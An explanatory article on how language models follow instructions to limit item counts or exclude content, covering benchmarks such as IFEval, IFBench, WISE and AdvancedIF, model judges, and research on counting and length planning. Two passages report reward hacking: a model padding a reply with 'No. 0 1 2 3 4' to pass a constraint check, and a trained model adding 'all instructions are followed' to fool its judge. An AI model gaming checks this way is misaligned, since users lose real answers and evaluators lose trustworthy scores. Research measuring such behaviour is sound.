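# Item limits and exclusions: how language models follow instructions to say less or leave things out

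## What are item limits and exclusions, and what counts as obeying them?

Item limits and exclusions are conditions that people attach when they ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for text. An item limit sets how many items the answer may contain (exactly N, at most N, or a range). An exclusion names something the answer must not contain, which may be a word, a product, a source or a whole topic. For example, the request "Suggest at most five restaurants near the station, no seafood, and leave out Luigi's" contains one item limit ("at most five") and two exclusions ("no seafood" and "leave out Luigi's").

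All three are constraints, meaning conditions that a user or developer places on the output in addition to the task itself. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) describes constraints as something the user adds to get a more useful answer, and gives "only answer with yes or no" as an example. Constraints can't always be clearly separated from the task, since in "list five ideas" the number is part of the task description. An answer can also obey some constraints and break others. Suppose the chatbot names four restaurants, none of which serves fish, and one of them is Luigi's. The answer scores two out of three on per-constraint compliance, which counts each constraint separately, but fails on joint compliance, which requires an answer to meet every constraint.

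### How a model takes account of a request

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the request x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The new token joins the text and the computation runs again, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product over its tokens:

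P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The words "at most five" and "Luigi's" are part of x, and they affect the answer only by shifting the probabilities. No step in this loop counts restaurants or checks a list of forbidden names.

How far they shift them depends on training. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet, which is a different aim from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which was a reasonable way to continue the text.

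Their remedy, which produced the InstructGPT models, had two parts. In the first, now usually called instruction tuning, contractors wrote good answers to requests and OpenAI trained the model further on these pairs, using about 13,000 prompts. The second part was preference training. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and from the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a single score r. For each pair with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training reduced the quantity

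−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards answers with high scores. Because the score is a single number for the whole answer, a sixth restaurant costs the model something only if the rankings had taught the reward model to mark it down. A contractor might well have ranked a rich answer with six entries above a thin one with five.

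In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues did evaluate constraints separately. Contractors filled in a dozen fields for each output, and one recorded whether it satisfied the constraint given in the instruction, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT met explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did, but its performance dropped when a request contained several of them, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or when it had to write a summary in a set number of sentences. Constraints soon became a research subject of their own. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test, IFEval, entirely from constraints that a program can check. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gathered 1,446 constraints from real conversations with chatbots.

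### The two constraints written as formulas

Let items(y) be the list of items in an output y, let N be the limit, and let E be the set of things the user has excluded. Then the two constraints are:

- item limit: |items(y)| ≤ N, or = N for an exact count, or between two bounds for a range;
- exclusion: no member of items(y) belongs to E.

In the restaurant request N is 5, and E contains Luigi's together with every seafood restaurant.

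An answer that suggests no restaurants satisfies both the limit and the exclusion, so a test that checked only those conditions would pass an empty answer. An empty answer would fail a requirement to give an exact number of restaurants or to include something. Once a sixth restaurant or the name of an excluded one appears, the answer has failed whatever comes after it, because ordinary decoding never removes tokens already generated. An answer that is still short of a minimum, however, can reach it later.

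The notation hides several decisions that the user has usually not made, such as whether the number is exact. "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" is one of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to illustrate typical use. Presumably "five" means exactly five, but a person may not mind getting six good ideas, while a developer whose web page has room for only five will. Whoever grades the answer has to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, who had not written the customers' prompts, could infer an intention that the customer never had. Test designers avoid the problem by stating the relation. Zhou and colleagues ask for "exactly" so many bullet points, and for "at least", "around" or "at most" so many words. Even then, somebody has to set a tolerance for "around".

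The number of items in an answer depends on the rule used to count them. Google Research's test code for IFEval's checking programs counts a bullet point as any line that starts with an asterisk or a dash, indented or not. It doesn't count an asterisk in the middle of a sentence or a row of three used as a divider. A bulleted list of five restaurants with an indented bullet for each address therefore has ten items, while a sentence that names five restaurants has none. Both counts are correct under the rule, but a user who doesn't know it might count differently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) deals with this by defining the unit in the instruction. Its prompts ask for "Exactly {N} items" in a list marked with dashes, and they define a word as any stretch of characters between spaces. These exact definitions also made it possible to discard requests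 that no answer can satisfy, such as one that calls for short sentences but sets a minimum sentence length above the maximum for a short one.

Membership in E raises the most questions. If a user bans "Paris", the ban may cover the word, its derivatives, the city under any description, or the whole subject:

| What the ban covers | Text that breaks it | What can detect the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Paris" | "Paris is crowded in August." | A search for the whole word |
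| Words built on it | "a Parisian café" | A search for the letters, which also flags "comparison" |
| The city, however described | "the French capital" | A reader, or a language model acting as one |
| The topic | "Book the Eiffel Tower early." | A reader, or a language model acting as one |

Google Research's code uses the narrowest reading, in which a ban covers only the whole word. One of its test cases bans "gene" and "transform", and a passage that contains "Generative" and "Transformer" passes. Under the same rule, a ban on "Paris" would allow "Parisian". The code ignores capitalization, so a ban on "POWER" also bans "power".

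An exclusion can apply to only the listed items or to the whole reply. If a reply lists four suitable restaurants and ends with "I have left out Luigi's, as you asked," no listed item belongs to E, so the formula above holds, but a search for "Luigi's" finds a violation. Most diners would accept that reply, but a company that has banned a competitor's name from its chatbot would want the name absent from the whole reply.

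### Form, meaning and what a program can check

These cases differ in whether the constraint concerns the form of the text or its meaning. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) distinguishes "hard" constraints, such as length and the inclusion or exclusion of specific terms, from "soft" ones, such as tone, method of reasoning and organisation. A hard constraint is normally a verifiable constraint, meaning that a short program can check it without judgement. The program or model that decides whether an output meets a constraint is called the verifier. Programs are attractive verifiers because their checks are scalable and reproducible, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes. However, a program works on characters, and there is no agreed way to define "write with a funny tone", an example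 from Zhou and colleagues, in terms of characters. They acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable, even among those they chose for being verifiable.

Item limits and exclusions can both concern form or meaning. "Leave out Luigi's" is about as easy to check as a constraint can be. A list of seafood words wouldn't be enough to check "no seafood", because a verifier would also need the menus and would need to know whether one prawn dish makes a seafood restaurant. Meaning matters for item limits too. If two of five "ideas" are the same idea in different words, a program counts five where a careful reader counts four.

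Researchers usually check constraints on meaning with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, instead of a program. In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give the judge the request, the response and one constraint, and ask whether the response satisfies the constraint, yes or no. They chose this method because real users also write "softer" constraints on content, quality and style. The judge's verdicts are themselves uncertain. To reduce this uncertainty, Canaverde and colleagues kept only constraints on which three judge models returned the same verdict in at least 70% of the contexts tried. This filter was meant to remove requests such as "Write a creative response."

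Such filtering makes the scores more reliable but narrows the range of instructions they cover. Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints on an answer's topics and details, which were harder to extract and less widely applicable, so their pool probably doesn't include bans on topics. They also dropped constraints that models tend to satisfy unprompted. That is sensible, because satisfying such a constraint is little evidence that a model followed the instruction. But it also removes many everyday exclusions, which name things that would appear only occasionally anyway. "Don't use any pronouns", one of their examples, passes this filter because almost any answer would otherwise contain some.

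Studies also classify these instructions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) gives the number of items its own "numeric" category, separate from length in words or characters. The separation is useful because an answer can keep to five items and still run to two thousand words. Lior and colleagues have no category for item counts, and they group instructions to include something with instructions to avoid it.

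### Exclusions in working applications

Ordinary users often write constraints like these. Lior and colleagues selected 7,523 requests that contained constraints from public chat logs and found 24,731 distinct constraints in them. "Include/Avoid" was one of the two most common types, along with instructions about what to emphasise. That type combines inclusions and exclusions, so there is no figure for exclusions alone.

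Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications on GitHub. A prompt template is a fixed set of instructions with gaps that the application fills in, for instance with a user's question. Of the templates, 35.7% contained constraints. Of the constraints identified, 46.0% were exclusions, 35.6% were inclusions and 10.5% were word counts. A language model, Llama 3 70B, assigned these labels, and the exclusion category is wider than exclusion as defined here. It includes "don't try to make up an answer", which forbids a behaviour but doesn't name anything specific to leave out. An item limit, "include at most 10 of the most related links", is given as an example of inclusion. Even so, it is safe to say that developers very often tell models what not to write.

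Mao and colleagues also tested whether one such instruction works. Many applications ask for output in JSON, a structured format that other programs read, and those programs can fail if the model adds a friendly sentence before or after the JSON. The researchers took 15 filled-in prompts that already described the desired JSON in detail and added a sentence telling the model to provide no other text. The added sentence raised the share of outputs that were clean JSON from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 70B and from 86.67% to 100% for GPT-4o.

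So a plain exclusion can work, even with models from 2024. But the test used only 15 prompts, and GPT-4o's improvement amounts to two outputs. The result also depends on what counts as extra text. By the paper's count, 16.67% of outputs came wrapped in the marks that chatbots use to display code. Mao and colleagues did not treat these as violations, although a program that requires an exact format might reject them. The exclusion was also easy to obey, because the prompt already specified what to write instead, and the unwanted text was a remark around the answer rather than a name or topic that the subject calls to mind.

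## How is compliance tested, and how do current models score?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed scoring rule, to rank models and find which constraints they often fail to follow. A trial with 15 prompts can't do either, though it can show that one instruction works.

### IFEval

The best-known benchmark for constraints is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google published in November 2023. It is based on 25 constraint templates with gaps to fill in. The three closest to item limits and exclusions are a requirement for exactly N bullet points, a ban on listed keywords and a ban on commas. Most of the others concern length, format, capital letters or fixed phrases, so a model's total score is a poor measure of how well it keeps to a limit of five items.

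The researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task such as "write an essay". Random combinations can clash, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed those. A language model then reworded the remaining prompts, because a model might otherwise do well by recognising familiar phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. The finished set has 541 prompts.

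For the strict score, the checking program examines the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this rejects some answers a person would accept. For example, if a model has to end an email with a given sentence and puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type make the check fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, for which the program examines eight versions of the answer: the original and those made by deleting the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Deleting the first line removes openers such as "Sure, here it is:". The constraint counts as met if any version passes.

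Both scores come at two levels. The instruction-level score is per-constraint compliance, and the prompt-level score is joint compliance. Suppose a user asks for dishes for a cold evening, in exactly three bullet points and without the keyword "soup". The model opens with the line "Here are three ideas besides soup:" and then lists lentil stew, baked potatoes and mushroom risotto, one to a bullet. The four scores come out as follows:

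| Scoring | Exactly three bullets | No "soup" | Instruction level | Prompt level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Met | Broken by the opening line | 1 of 2 | Fail |
| Loose | Met | Met once the opening line is gone | 2 of 2 | Pass |

The loose score seems fairer here, since the user presumably wanted no soup among the dishes. But Zhou and colleagues warn that it can also pass answers that break a constraint, such as one that exceeds a word limit only because of its first line. The same can happen with item limits. If the model ends its answer after four dishes, the version without the last line has the required three bullets, so the answer passes. A list of five with no opening or closing line also passes, because one version removes both the first and last lines. The strict score is therefore safer for checking an exact number of items.

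In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints under strict scoring and met every constraint in 76.89% of the prompts. Under loose scoring, the figures were 85.37% and 79.30%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.76% and 43.07% under strict scoring.

Models have since improved on those results and now score close to the maximum. The tracking site LLM Reference lists a top IFEval score of 96.8%, from October 2026. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, is listed at 96.7%, which its developer, Liquid AI, reported in November. The site does not record which test software produced these scores, so the 0.1-point difference is not meaningful. But with so small a model this close to the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish good models from each other.

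### IFBench and the newest scores

In 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned its 25 templates rather than a general ability to follow constraints. Developers' training methods supported this suspicion. For example, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

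IFBench uses 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval. Some are based on what users of language models said they had tried to make models do, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. As in IFEval, each constraint has a program that checks compliance. The researchers added the constraints to real, unreleased user messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, so that no model could have trained on the messages. Human annotators then checked that each constraint suited its message. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. In a second version, the model first answers without the constraint and then has to rewrite its answer to comply.

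Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the fall from above 80% to overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted to the particular examples in a test and does much worse on new ones. The comparison does not fully establish this, because they also chose constraints for being challenging. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is probably harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither. The paper's training experiments are better evidence of overfitting, because adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench.

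Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created the benchmark, reported a top score of 82.9%, from xAI's Grok 4.20. Google's recent models scored between 77% and 78%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. On *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, the top score in late November 2026 was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3 at its medium setting. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%.

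The record has therefore risen by less than half a point in six months. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that following complex instructions has little in common with the skills that labs train hardest, such as coding and tool use, so training those skills seldom improves it. Attention may also have moved to agentic work, in which models carry out longer tasks with tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its overall index of model ability towards such work in June.

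Claude's low scores are harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on that overall index in May, yet it was nearly 20 points behind on IFBench. It may be worse at following constraints, but IFBench's programs check only the constraint, so a model can also raise its score by neglecting the rest of the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when asked a question and told to include exactly five numbers, replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three model judges gave that reply an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, against 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer to the same question without the constraint. Across the frontier models in that study, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower answer quality. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how much answer quality it gives up to meet the constraint,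 which many users would not count as following instructions well.

### The same requirement in different words

Scores also depend on how the benchmark words its constraints. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a test called WISE, which changes only the wording of the constraint and keeps the task and the checking program the same.

They wrote 100 short factual requests and gave each a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every request three times in each wording. The program split the whole reply at its spaces and checked whether the number of words was exactly right. Two Gemini models produced replies of only about three words whatever the target. The researchers could not rule out a fault in the way their software had saved these replies, so they left both models out of the main analysis. The other eleven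 complied at these rates:

| Wording of the constraint | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

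Compliance was 20.5 percentage points lower with the worst wording than with the plain one (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 29.0). Replies missed the target by an average of 0.7 words with the plain wording and 3.0 with the worst. The drop in compliance varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 82.3% to 79.0%. In one pair of replies with a target of five words, Haiku wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" for the plain wording and added a sixth word, "here", for the worst one.

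It would be natural to blame negation, which language models have long handled badly. But the last two wordings in the table are negative as well, one of them doubly so, and they cost little or nothing. Zhan and colleagues tested the idea directly by adding two affirmative wordings, one longer than the original and one that puts the number at the end. They compared these on nine models whose settings they could match to the first experiment:

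| Wording of the constraint | Nine models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% | 49.3% | 80.7% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% | 34.7% | 64.3% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% | 21.7% | 35.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% | 5.0% | 83.0% |

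A sentence with no negation therefore lowered compliance almost as much as the avoidance wording, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it lowered it far more. Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, the position of the number, and the scope and polarity of the sentence all contribute. Familiar phrasing may be a simpler explanation. The three wordings that did best in the first experiment all contain the unbroken phrase "exactly N words", which is probably common in training data, and the three that did worst do not. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary the phrase on its own.

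To check whether some wordings were less clear than others, the researchers asked five people whether various wordings required exactly N words. At least 90% of the judgments for every wording were yes. All the judgments were yes for both the plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second. Five annotators are few, but their agreement makes it unlikely that ambiguity explains the gap.

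The effect extends to other constraints, although its size varies. When told to use a given keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive wording, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an avoidance wording. In most failures under the avoidance wording, the models left the keyword out altogether. They may have reacted to "avoid" and the keyword without working out how the two were related. The spread was smaller with a looser target of 8 to 12 words, where compliance ranged from 89.4% with the positive wording to 80.6% with the avoidance wording.

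When the constraint was to return only valid JSON, avoidance wording scored highest, at 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for positive wording. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that which wording works better depends on the constraint. However, nearly all of the improvement comes from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0% and so added eight points to the six-model average by itself. DeepSeek Chat got worse, and two of the Claude models failed every time with every wording.

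Wording can change which model scores highest. With the terse instruction "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped places compared with the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth as its compliance fell from 80.7% to 24.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. A milder avoidance wording reversed only 7.4% of the pairs. The fall from first to fifth is hard to attribute to chance, though some swaps are expected among models with similar scores.

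None of these tasks involved a list of items or a banned word, and GPT-5.5 answered with its reasoning switched off, so the percentages do not carry over to everyday item limits and exclusions. The practical advice is still easy to follow for limits, where a prompt can say "exactly five restaurants" instead of "no number of restaurants other than five". An exclusion is harder to phrase positively, since "leave out Luigi's" has no equally short affirmative form.

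### Constraints on meaning

Suppose the model in the soup example had answered with three bullets reading "lentil stew or baked potatoes", "mushroom risotto" and "minestrone". Both of IFEval's programs would pass this answer, even under strict scoring, because neither can detect two items in one bullet or banned content under another name. A person would count four dishes and notice that minestrone is a soup.

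Benchmarks usually rely on a model judge to catch such cases, and the judge works better with precise questions. Many therefore supply a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one request. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses requests and rubrics written by human experts. Its 1,645 conversations average six to ten criteria each, depending on the type. Some are single requests with many constraints. In others, the constraints come from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot.

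One AdvancedIF rubric contains both an item limit and an exclusion. The user wants hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The first of the seven criteria is that the response recommends five to eight hikes, and the last is that it replaces two named trails from the previous reply with different ones. Others cover the headings, the order of the hikes and the format of the times. A human expert graded one answer and found that it listed eight hikes and had replaced the two trails, but its headings were bold without being italic and underlined. The answer met six of the seven criteria and still failed, because AdvancedIF counts an answer as correct only if it meets all of them.

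On this measure, GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8% when it reasoned before answering and 58.2% with minimal thinking. GPT-5 did best on single requests, at 86.9%, and scored about 14 points lower when constraints came from a system prompt. These models date from 2025, and He and colleagues kept only requests that a model had already failed, so newer models should do better on ordinary requests.

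The scores also depend on the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which checks each criterion separately. He and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For a given verdict, such as "violated", precision P is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right, and recall R is the share of real violations that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

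F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 was 0.723 for o3-mini and 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. Judging errors matter more when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in twenty, and its errors were independent, a perfect answer with seven criteria would pass only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Judges can also score answers too highly. When He and colleagues used judges to train a model, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high marks.

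Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, examined such errors across 22 judges. They collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Checking scripts settled the constraints of some instructions, and 22 trained students judged the rest, with two students working independently on each answer and a third person resolving disagreements. The researchers then measured how well each judge recognised the constraints that an answer met and those that it violated. They also tested whether the judge could rank several answers to the same instruction. One answer ranked above another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. The ranking score is a correlation, equal to 1 when the judge's order matches the human one and around 0 when the two are unrelated. A fresh group of people took the same test for comparison:

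| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

All the judges score well in the first column, but high scores there are easy to get. About 74.6% of the constraints had been met, so a judge that answered "yes" every time would have a precision of 0.746, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.85. Llama 3.3 70B does no better than that. The second column is more informative, and even the best model scores lower there than people, who reach only 0.744. Missed violations are the worrying errors for exclusions, because a judge that makes them will pass an answer that discusses a banned topic.

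Judges did comparatively well on numerical and format constraints, which a program can often check anyway. They did worst on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation, where the gap between models and people was also widest. Wen and colleagues did not report exclusions separately, so it is unclear how well judges assess instructions like "no seafood" or "don't discuss politics". Answers from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because their mistakes are fewer and less obvious. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed part of the gap with people.

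A judge's accuracy also depends on how it is used. The general-purpose models ranked answers better when they checked one constraint at a time than when they compared whole answers. Comparing whole answers lowered the score of the best one, Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.572 to 0.513, and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0.054, which is close to guessing. None of the dedicated reward models scored above 0.2. Switching off reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority verdict of five attempts raised its score to 0.484, and more attempts didn't improve it further.

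## Why do models return more or fewer items than asked?

A model that returns seven restaurants when the user asked for five may have lost count. It may also have planned a longer answer before it wrote the first name, or training may have taught it that longer answers earn higher ratings. If the model miscounts, it should make errors in both directions, and more of them on longer lists. If it planned too long an answer, the plan should be visible in its internal state before it starts writing. If it learned to prefer long answers, its lists should go over the limit but not under it, even when the limit is small.

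Researchers have tested counting on lists of items and shown that models treat a stated number of items as a target. But most evidence on planned length and the preference for long answers comes from counts of words or tokens, so applying it to item limits is an inference.

### Counting a list that already exists

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open-weight chat models lists in brackets and asked for the number of items in each as a single integer. Each model received the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, made of common English words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. On common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

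The models made different kinds of errors. Qwen 2.5 32B tended to replace an odd number with a nearby even one. It correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, usually answering "12". OLMo's errors clustered on a few mid-range numbers, mainly 8, 9 and 11. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

All seven models tested counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This weakens one popular explanation, that models miscount because they receive text as tokens and can't tell how the pieces group into items. The strings were also easier to tell apart, however, which may have helped. The correct number often seems to be present in the model even when its answer is wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates some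 quantity from a model's internal state, to recover the true count. On lists that the model had miscounted, the probe was right 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled counts. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, but this result suggests that the error arises late, when the model turns its internal state into a digit. Accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for three of the models when the prompt had them write out the items before giving the total.

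These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones count short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), on lists of up to 20 items, the Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters was right 96% of the time and the one with nine billion was right 100% of the time. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how far 205 models could count using strings of identical items, which are especially hard because no item can serve as a landmark. The median model usually gave the exact count up to 50 items, and the best one up to 627. Letting models reason first did not raise the median. A limit of five or ten items is far below these numbers, so an inability to count is a poor explanation for a current model returning seven restaurants instead of five.

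Words in a sentence appear to be much harder to count than items in a list. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that 11 models counted the words correctly at least 95% of the time in sentences of one or two words, but on average less than 20% of the time in sentences of ten. The prompt asked for the number of "tokens", which may have confused models whose own tokens are often parts of words. Even so, the difference between counting words and counting items is a reason not to use a model's failures with word limits, such as those in WISE, to judge how it handles item limits.

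### Stopping a list at the right point

To stop a list at the right length, a model has to keep count as it writes and compare that count with the limit each time it could start a new item, which is a different task from counting a finished list. Ordinary decoding doesn't force that comparison. If a user asks for five restaurants, whether the list stops after the fifth depends on how likely the model is to end it rather than add another bullet.

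Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, tested models on counting items and on producing a requested number of them. For counting, they repeated a letter or word many times and asked the model how many there were. For production, they asked it to write a letter or word a given number of times, from 10 to 100. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3. One prompt told the model to count and to write numbers or other markers to keep track. Another let the model choose its method, and two more ruled out visible markers.

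With visible markers, the best proprietary models produced the right number almost every time, and the open-weight models also did well. The same prompt worked less well when the task was to count a given string. When the prompt did not mention counting, no model was reliable at either task, although the GPT and Gemini models stayed fairly close to the target. Errors grew with the target number, as one would expect if the models were miscounting.

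The Llama models undercounted when asked to count items and wrote too many when asked to produce them. Both errors may have the same source, since a model that counts twelve words as ten will write twelve when asked for ten. Hou and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B. When the model had to count without markers, its state changed steadily with each item, so some part of it was tracking progress. They infer that Llama lacks a way to compare this signal with the requested number, though they did not test this directly.

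This is the most direct evidence that stopping can fail separately from counting. But the smallest target was ten, and the main results come from copies of a single letter or word, which the researchers found slightly harder to count than varied items. Short, varied lists seem easier. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two small models had to find between one and ten city names with scores in a long passage, list them with dashes instead of numbers, and then state the total. Qwen3-8B got both the list and the total entirely right in 297 of 300 trials, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 229. But these lists ended when there were no more cities in the passage. The experiment did not test whether a model can stop while there are many more items to list, as it must when a user asks for five restaurants in a large city.

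Numbering the items helps because it puts the count in the text. In a bulleted list, the model has to work out its position from all the items so far. In a numbered list, it only has to compare the latest number, such as "5", with the "five" in the request. The internal measurements fit this account. When Llama could write markers, the steady signal largely disappeared, and Hou and colleagues think the model relied on the last number it had written.

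Continuing the numbers is also easy for a model. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that turn an element of a sequence into the next one, such as "2" into "3". In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, a successor head made the largest contribution on all 64 numbered-sequence prompts that the researchers tested. The same head would presumably supply "6" after the fifth item even if the user asked for only five. Numbering therefore helps the model track its place in the list, but the model still has to stop at the limit, unless a decoder that counts items enforces it.

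### Planning the wrong length

A model's internal state contains information about how long its answer will be. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the number of tokens in an answer from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. For four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. The correlation remained strong on prompts from a different dataset, although the predictions were less accurate. The correlation was weaker for the base models. The probes predicted answer length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it themselves.

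Dong and colleagues call this planning, but their result could also arise because some requests need longer answers than others. A probe that recognised a request for an essay could predict a long answer even if the model had not settled on a length. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the information they found influences the answer. They also did not vary the requested length or number of items, so their results can't show whether a model that overruns a limit had planned to do so.

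Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *LIFEBENCH* (NeurIPS 2025), tested how well 26 models follow a requested length. They collected 360 tasks in English and Chinese: questions to answer, texts to summarise, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task appeared with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and with three relations, "equal to", "at most" and "at least". That makes 10,800 requests. If the request is for c words and the answer has L, the deviation is

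D = (L − c) / c,

and the score for an exact length is

100 · e^(5D) if D is negative, and 100 · e^(−2D) otherwise.

An answer that is 20% too long therefore scores 67, and one that is 20% too short scores 37. The researchers penalised long answers less because a user can cut them. The "at most" and "at least" scores use similar formulas. These are the averages for some of the models:

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
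|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on exact lengths. Models did better on upper limits, but this is weak evidence that they can control length, because any sufficiently short answer satisfies an upper limit. GPT-4o scored lower on minimum lengths, which suggests that it fell short more often than it ran over. For requests of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

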